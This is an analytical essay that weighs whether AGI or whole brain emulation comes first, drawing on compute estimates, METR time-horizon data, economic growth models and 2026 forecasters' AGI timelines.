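This argument requires a weak definition of AGI, such as Legg's "minimal AGI", and an emulation that learns, runs at human speed and counts as AI. It doesn't apply to flies or mice, whose emulations could easily come before AGI. It also doesn't establish how much more likely AGI is than emulation. The two would be equally likely if every other route to AGI were hopeless, so showing that AGI is easier still requires evidence that other routes work.

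One objection to the first premise is that some definitions of AGI go beyond any human. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single brain shows that this is possible, but a large enough group of experts does, since the group is also a physical system. The group doesn't show that one machine could do all of it cheaply.

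Brains might also do something that no digital computer can. That would be a bigger obstacle to emulation than to AGI, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's process, while an AGI could reach the same result another way.

The second premise allows many designs, but a good one may still be hard to find. An engine and wings can be combined in countless ways, and almost none of the resulting machines would fly. A team copying a brain at least knows that the original works. For decades AI researchers had no good reply to this objection. Now they can point to language models, which write programs and pass professional exams without spikes or neuromodulators. These models show that many human abilities don't require a brain's design, though not that other designs can supply all of them.

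The third premise depends on how training works. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. The network predicts the next word of a text, a formula measures the error, and software nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the network predicts well, although nobody chose its parameters or can explain most of them, much as natural selection produced the brain without anyone understanding how it works.

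But training improves a model only at tasks that people or software can score. A model's text predictions can be scored at every word, and a program can be scored by running it. A decision about which research question to spend five years on is much harder to score. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Natural selection produced general intelligence with only a crude score, survival and reproduction, but it took hundreds of millions of years. For work that nobody can score quickly, the third premise therefore depends on skill learned on checkable tasks carrying over, which is uncertain.

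Training can help with emulation too, as in Kording and colleagues' plan to predict how synapses behave from images of them, but someone first has to measure that behavior in living tissue. An AI developer can often test a change on a computer within days. The developer can also sell a model that does only half of what people do, while there is much less demand for half an emulated brain.

### The case for emulation first

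In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom compared emulation with AI and favoured emulation. It had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

The best argument that emulation is easier is that it depends more on measurement than on insight. A team emulating a brain needs better scanners, better models of cells and bigger computers, and it can track its progress in cubic millimetres and dollars per neuron. Designing a mind from scratch requires an unknown number of new ideas. AI's record in 2008 supported this argument, since researchers had spent fifty years solving problems such as chess that turned out to need much less intelligence than expected.

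Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and the typical answer was 5–10%. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, so in *The Age of Em* he expected emulations to come first. The survey was informal, and the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that emulation needed less theoretical insight than AI but depended on several technologies that didn't exist yet. He was therefore confident that emulation wouldn't arrive within about fifteen years. He couldn't rule out AI arriving that soon, because somebody might have the right idea at any time, even if that was unlikely. On this view, AI could come much sooner than emulation or much later.

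Since then, AI researchers have found that they can often get better results by making networks larger and training them for longer, without a new theory of intelligence. This gave them trends to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues multiply three: each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware is 2.5 times as high, and algorithms need only a third of the computing for the same result.

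1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. We can't tell from this rate how far away AGI is, because nobody knows how much effective compute it needs. Even so, the rate removes much of the advantage that the 2008 roadmap gave to emulation. Hanson's respondents were also describing the years before most of this growth.

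The goal of whole brain emulation has turned out to be less well defined than it looked, as forty years of work on the worm C. elegans have lengthened the list of things to measure. Emulation could still arrive before AGI if AI training stalls on work that nobody can score, because copying a brain doesn't require anyone to score its thinking.

### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough for a machine to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He did not estimate how much an emulation would need.

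One of his methods counts signals. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations for each spike that arrives:

- low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Another method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to erasing about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. After weighing several methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

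Language models provide a useful comparison. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses its "active" parameters, and each of those takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs:

2 × 200 billion × 50 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

| What the computer runs | FLOP/s | Multiple of the language model |
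|---|---|---|
| Language model, 50 tokens a second | 2 × 10^13 | 1 |
| The brain's tasks, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 50 |
| Human emulation with five compartments per neuron, skipping idle synapses | 3 × 10^17 | 15,000 |
| The same emulation, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 700,000 |
| Human emulation at level 5 of the 2008 roadmap | 10^22 | 500 million |

Even the least demanding emulation in the table needs 300 times as much computing power as Carlsmith's central figure. It has to track what happens inside every neuron, even if that doesn't affect the task, while an AGI can skip whatever doesn't help.

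Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for hardware, and nobody has the software that would make that hardware do everything a brain can. The table therefore doesn't mean that a language model is a fiftieth as clever as a person. If a model matches people at some task while using far less compute, that task doesn't need 10^15 FLOP/s.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the brain's computing power to be much higher, at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, so the bottom of their range was about 10^16 FLOP/s. The language model in the table uses 500 times less than that. This doesn't refute them, because by AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work. But a good deal of desk work has turned out to need far less computing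 than their range suggests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that if a machine can use any design, the amount of computing a brain does is a poor guide to how much the machine will need, just as a bird's energy use is a poor guide to an aircraft's. That is a fair objection to treating 10^15 operations a second as a prediction, but the figure is still useful as a rough check on whether hardware is the obstacle. A single H100 chip can already do about 10^15 operations a second at the lower numerical precision that AI models use.

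Training a model takes far more computing than running it for a second, and Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate that cost too. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, one estimate treats a person's upbringing as a training run. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's rate:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

At the other extreme, she assumed that developers would have to repeat all the computing done by every nervous system over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Her other estimates fell in between, and most were based on how much data a neural network with about the brain's computing power would need. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would take 17 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest.

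The low estimate was too low, at least for stricter definitions of AGI. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times the computation in the imagined upbringing. The resulting models stored far more facts than any 32-year-old, but they couldn't learn a new job the way a person that age does. Models trained with current methods seem to learn less from each operation than a child does.

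### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do with computing power is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance that a system completes a task of length t, the curve is:

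ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

α is higher for more capable systems, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, with t in minutes, α = 3 and β = 0.5, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By March 2025, the best models had reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of every seven months.

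The growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks left that the model couldn't do.

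The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR might have recruited better people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too.

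Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

An AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a worker for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone experienced in the job. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs don't have. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

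OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Even in October, agents finished fewer than half of these tasks without help, though the tasks are far shorter than 27 hours.

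Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. For September, he finds that the 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores (26.7 hours) is 133 times the one from OpenAI's in-house results (about 12 minutes). Some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam discusses this objection. He is right that benchmark horizons shouldn't be taken to describe office work. But success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the in-house figures are also evidence of rapid progress.

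Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence, because it includes problems that no human had solved. Besides OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checkable AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Such results make it hard to argue that difficult abstract reasoning requires a brain or a copy of one. But mathematics is the kind of subject where AI training works best, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

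### What AI systems still lack

Judgement is harder to train because there is often no quick way to score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

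Many sceptics consider the inability to learn on the job the most important gap between current AI and AGI. Most language models keep their parameters fixed after training, so they have to rely on notes to retain what they learn later. Notes work well for facts, but reading them can't replace experience in skills such as negotiating.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a machine learning by trial and error at a human pace would need years to learn many skills, as people do. They gave only a 40% chance that anyone would find a faster method by 2043. The best reply is that thousands of copies of a machine can practise at once and pool what they learn. That works for writing software, but it helps much less where feedback is slow, as when a company has to wait a year to find out whether a customer renews a contract.

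Long tasks also give unreliable systems more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work. Under this model, if an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human 27 hours, its chance of success would halve with every 27 hours added to the task. It would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 hours, but 99% of the time only at tasks shorter than 24 minutes.

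OpenAI's in-house figures don't fit this model. If length were the main cause of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rate fell only to 35%. The kind of task seems to matter more. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An employer could still benefit from giving agents only the tasks they do well, but agents limited to those tasks would fall short of AGI.

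Physical skill is the ability that definitions of AGI most often leave out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require it because their standard covers nearly all valuable work. They noted that robots still couldn't do basic tasks after decades of effort, and gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist by 2043 if AGI arrived first. Emulation would face the same problem, because an emulated plumber would also need a robot body. The plumber would have to relearn much of the trade unless the robot's hands moved and sensed touch like human ones.

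## What transformative AI needs beyond capable systems

A system could have every ability in a definition of AGI and still barely change the economy. For growth to speed up tenfold, the system must also be cheap enough to run in huge numbers, firms and governments must adopt it, and the supply of chips, energy and machines must keep up. Tasks that still need people must also not limit growth, and economists argue most about this condition.

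Price looks like the easiest condition to meet, at least for software. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and another in which it fell 13-fold. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a simple model with no new technology to calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for rapid growth. An economy that saves a fifth of its income grows by over 30% a year if an extra AI worker, as productive as an average American, costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that the 2023 hardware for one such worker would cost roughly that much if the software needed 10^15 FLOP/s. If the software needed ten times as much computing power, such growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

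Energy and land would allow output to rise perhaps a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that only 1.5% of habitable land is built up. The speed of construction is a tighter limit. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%, while catching up with technology that richer countries already had. The whole world would have to grow by about 30% a year, twice China's peak.

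### How one human task can limit output

Suppose that AI can do nine-tenths of the work in an economy and people have to do the rest. If X is the amount of automated work and L the amount of human work, both starting at 1, then:

output = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/L)

| Automated work (X) | Output if L stays at 1 | Output if L rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 92 |
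| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

If the amount of human work stays the same, output can rise at most tenfold, however much the machines do. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in under nine years.

The last column assumes that everyone whose job disappears moves to the work that still needs people, which multiplies the amount of human work done there by ten. Erdil and Besiroglu get their own hundredfold figure this way. It would allow more than 17 years of 30% growth, but only if people who change jobs do the new work as well as anyone else, such as an accountant who becomes a nurse.

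Economists call the remaining human tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for what happens when machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. The worked model uses s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of US output. Unlimited free thinking would then make the economy only about 19% larger. With the same share, the economy would grow by half if σ were 0.5 and more than triple if σ were 0.75.

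So the argument depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured under the right conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily machines can replace workers in general, and they come from an economy in which no large group of tasks was close to free.

The weak-link view has some historical support, since economic growth didn't speed up as computers spread. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a modern desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

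Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, because machines improve faster than people and so a task improves faster once it is automated. They measured the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, machines could have improved at about the same rate as people.

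### Automating research and the last tasks

The worked model also shows why the ceiling might not last. If automated work is unlimited and everyone moves to the fraction f of tasks that people still do, output is 1/f² times its original level. Automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23%, but reducing the human share from 20% to 10% quadruples it, as does each further halving. Steady automation would therefore produce unimpressive growth for years, then extremely fast growth when few human tasks remained, and the ceiling would disappear once people had no essential tasks left.

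Automating research adds a second feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that productivity rises with research effort to the power of 0.32, so twice the research eventually makes an economy about 25% more productive. In a fully automated economy, doubling all the machines and AI workers would roughly double output even without new ideas. Doubling the research as well gives:

2^(1 + 0.32) ≈ 2.5

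The economy gets back more than it put in and can spend the surplus on more machines and research, so growth keeps accelerating. This holds even if doubling the machines multiplies output by only 1.6 instead of 2.

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson's 2021 study of growth models found a similar feedback loop. But Davidson gave only a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI.

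Jones and Tonetti include both feedbacks in their simulations and usually get much slower growth. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, so the model can't describe a real economy by then. That scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

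Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones expects, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The two sides agree on much of the mathematics and disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last, hardest-to-automate tasks.

### Epoch AI's model and its critics

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) tries to connect growth theory with how developers build AI. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make consumers as well off as possible in the long run.

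Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70%. One reason is that GATE's default σ is about 0.6, twice the figure Jones and Tonetti use. They then made the model more pessimistic by adding nervous investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

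The default model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They think this figure is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, since the results for the first few years are the only ones anyone can check so far.

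Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that its model lets AI without a body replace all labour, though in practice much of that work would need robots. A commenter on *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE's consumers buy only one product. In a real economy, if AI made legal advice almost free, people would spend more of their income on things it hadn't made cheaper, such as housing, and those would increasingly determine the growth rate. The economist Ben Golub calls some of GATE's assumptions about costs controversial but values having equations to argue about. The model also leaves out anything AI might do to speed up other technologies, which could make it underestimate growth.

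In a growth model from RAND, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI can replace workers completely than when it only assists them. That increase would be remarkable, but far short of a tenfold acceleration.

### A technology that spreads slowly

These models mostly assume that firms use AI once it is worth using. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this step alone could take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and the slow spread of new ways of working through the economy. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in methods may do little to speed up changes in how people work. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI's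 effects will be minor.

Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one reason newer methods are adopted slowly. For example, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Use of chatbots has spread much faster, but Narayanan notes that when 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

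Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. On that view, even after the technology works, AI will not be transformative until institutions adapt.

The best reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. It argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. A language model needs no installation or committee approval, and one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and know the technology well. If AI speeds up their research, they may soon have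 systems that can help with the remaining obstacles, including bureaucracy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, adds that slow early effects don't prove that later effects will be slow.

The example of the doctors is less convincing than it seems, because a tool can spread quickly without raising output much. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may make fewer mistakes but doesn't necessarily see more patients. The argument about laboratories is stronger because it doesn't depend on hospitals. But the laboratories would first produce better AI, and someone would still have to build the factories and change the rules for treating patients.

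So far the figures seem to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Gordon (2026) reports in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results, and blames how companies are organised. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo saw no financial benefit from AI outside the technology industry and no sign that it was raising productivity growth. This is weak evidence about the long run, since AI Futures Project also expects the biggest early effects to be inside the laboratories.

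### Why more code need not mean more programs

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers took up AI early. In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, 62% of programmers already used it to help write code. But people also have to design a program, test it and decide when to release it.

Suppose that writing code is half the work of producing a new release, and that AI triples the amount of code a firm's programmers can write. In the worked model, the firm would produce only 50% more releases if nothing else changed. Even if coding took no work at all, releases would at most double unless AI also sped up testing, design and decisions about what to build.

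A firm that counted only changes to its code would therefore overestimate its gains. Programmers told to raise that count could also split their work into smaller changes.

### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditions like these to estimate the probability that, by 2043, AI will do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robots, and be in use on a large scale. An AGI that wrote best-selling books but cost too much to run widely wouldn't count. They divided the route to this outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

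| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
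| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

One objection to multiplying the probabilities is that the steps aren't independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances gives 0.1%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because success at the first few steps suggests that progress is easy, which makes the remaining steps more likely to succeed.

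Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Multiplying is correct if each estimate fully accounts for the earlier successes, and they say theirs do. They also think earlier successes make some later steps harder, since a country that fears a rival's AGI might start a war. But it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough when estimating the tenth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same warning about multiplying the probabilities of related objections to explosive growth.

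In 2023, the evidence about AI algorithms looked discouraging. Robots tripped on flat floors, several self-driving car companies had given up, and hospitals were short of radiologists, even though AI had been expected to replace them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cited the failure to simulate a worm, though that had more to do with missing biological data than with algorithms.

For work at a computer, the first three steps now look much more achievable than those estimates suggest. Public models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human player. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a human-level AGI might cost $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware. Eight H100s can run a 200-billion-parameter language model for many users at once, and renting them costs about $22 an hour at October's price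 of $2.74 per chip-hour. This evidence doesn't establish whether the three steps are achievable for nearly all human work, which includes nursing and plumbing as well as jobs that take months to learn.

If the first three steps were certain, the remaining seven would still give a probability of only 10%. The last five, which have little to do with how capable AI is, have a combined probability of 38%. Their probabilities also depend on timing. If the technology were ready by the early 2030s, there would be fewer years in which a war or pandemic could stop it, so greater optimism about the early steps should raise the later estimates too.

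### Whether narrower AI would be enough

AI might transform the world well before it can do nearly all human work. Genewein and colleagues argue that even without further breakthroughs, falling prices could turn the abilities of today's best systems into a cheap commodity. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They compare the result to an industrial revolution for thinking. GATE also produces growth above 20% long before AI can do everything. With Jones and Tonetti's value of σ, however, free cognitive labor without robots adds only the 19% noted earlier.

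AI that only did research could be a shortcut, because new ideas affect the whole economy. But research has weak links too. As Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If the worked model applies and scientists still have to do a tenth of the work, AI can raise research effort at most tenfold. By the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use, that would eventually make the economy about 2.1 times as productive (10^0.32), a huge gain but not a lasting acceleration. AI would have to do almost all of research to keep growth accelerating.

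AI could also be transformative without much effect on economic growth. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research will give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. A system that worked only on medicine might achieve that without being AGI, and most people would probably value those decades more than a few extra percentage points of growth.

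## When forecasters expect each, and in what order

AI researchers' dates for two similar milestones differed by 69 years in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor".

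| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A job consists mostly of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for jobs to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues think some may have ignored it.

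The questions also had different lead-ins. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may think of obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. Nobody knows which explanation is right, but the gap isn't due to chance, since it also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

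### How the question changes the answer

The question's wording changed the forecast dates even when the event was the same. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away, around 2040, with the first method and 34 years away, around 2057, with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

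They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain of 2030 and another of 2130. Averaging their dates gives 2080, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2030. The 2116 estimate is especially fragile because people who answered for fixed dates usually considered nothing later than 2073, so their probabilities for later years come only from the shape of the fitted curve.

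The same researchers ran a newer survey in 2024, which is listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years before the forecast date.

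### What forecasters predicted in 2026

Forecasts from 2026 name at least seven different events. Shane Legg's, "minimal AGI", is among the easiest to achieve. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November he put the chance above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) says Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or perhaps 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) says he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

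The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most detailed definition. The AI must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have very good records at predicting world events. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote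 the 2023 paper on explosive growth, gave his forecasts in a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November | AI does the cognitive things people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
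| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
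| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

The dates in the last two rows assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster with exactly those views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. Headlines that give 2050 as the expert date for AGI therefore make the experts sound more confident than they were.

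### Different events or different beliefs

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree, because someone could consistently expect AI to match a typical person in 2027 and the whole range of human thought a year or two later.

The gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a real disagreement. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat professionals at the 90th percentile, so, judged on ability alone, it can't be more likely than the institute's AGI by any given date. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028, and the median expert gave the institute's AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The institute's definition also limits price and requires the panel to agree. Those conditions might add a few years, but they can hardly account for two decades.

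Some of the disagreement may come from differences in evidence rather than judgement. The panel answered in April and May, before AI's autumn successes in mathematics and before METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. That estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind. Even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

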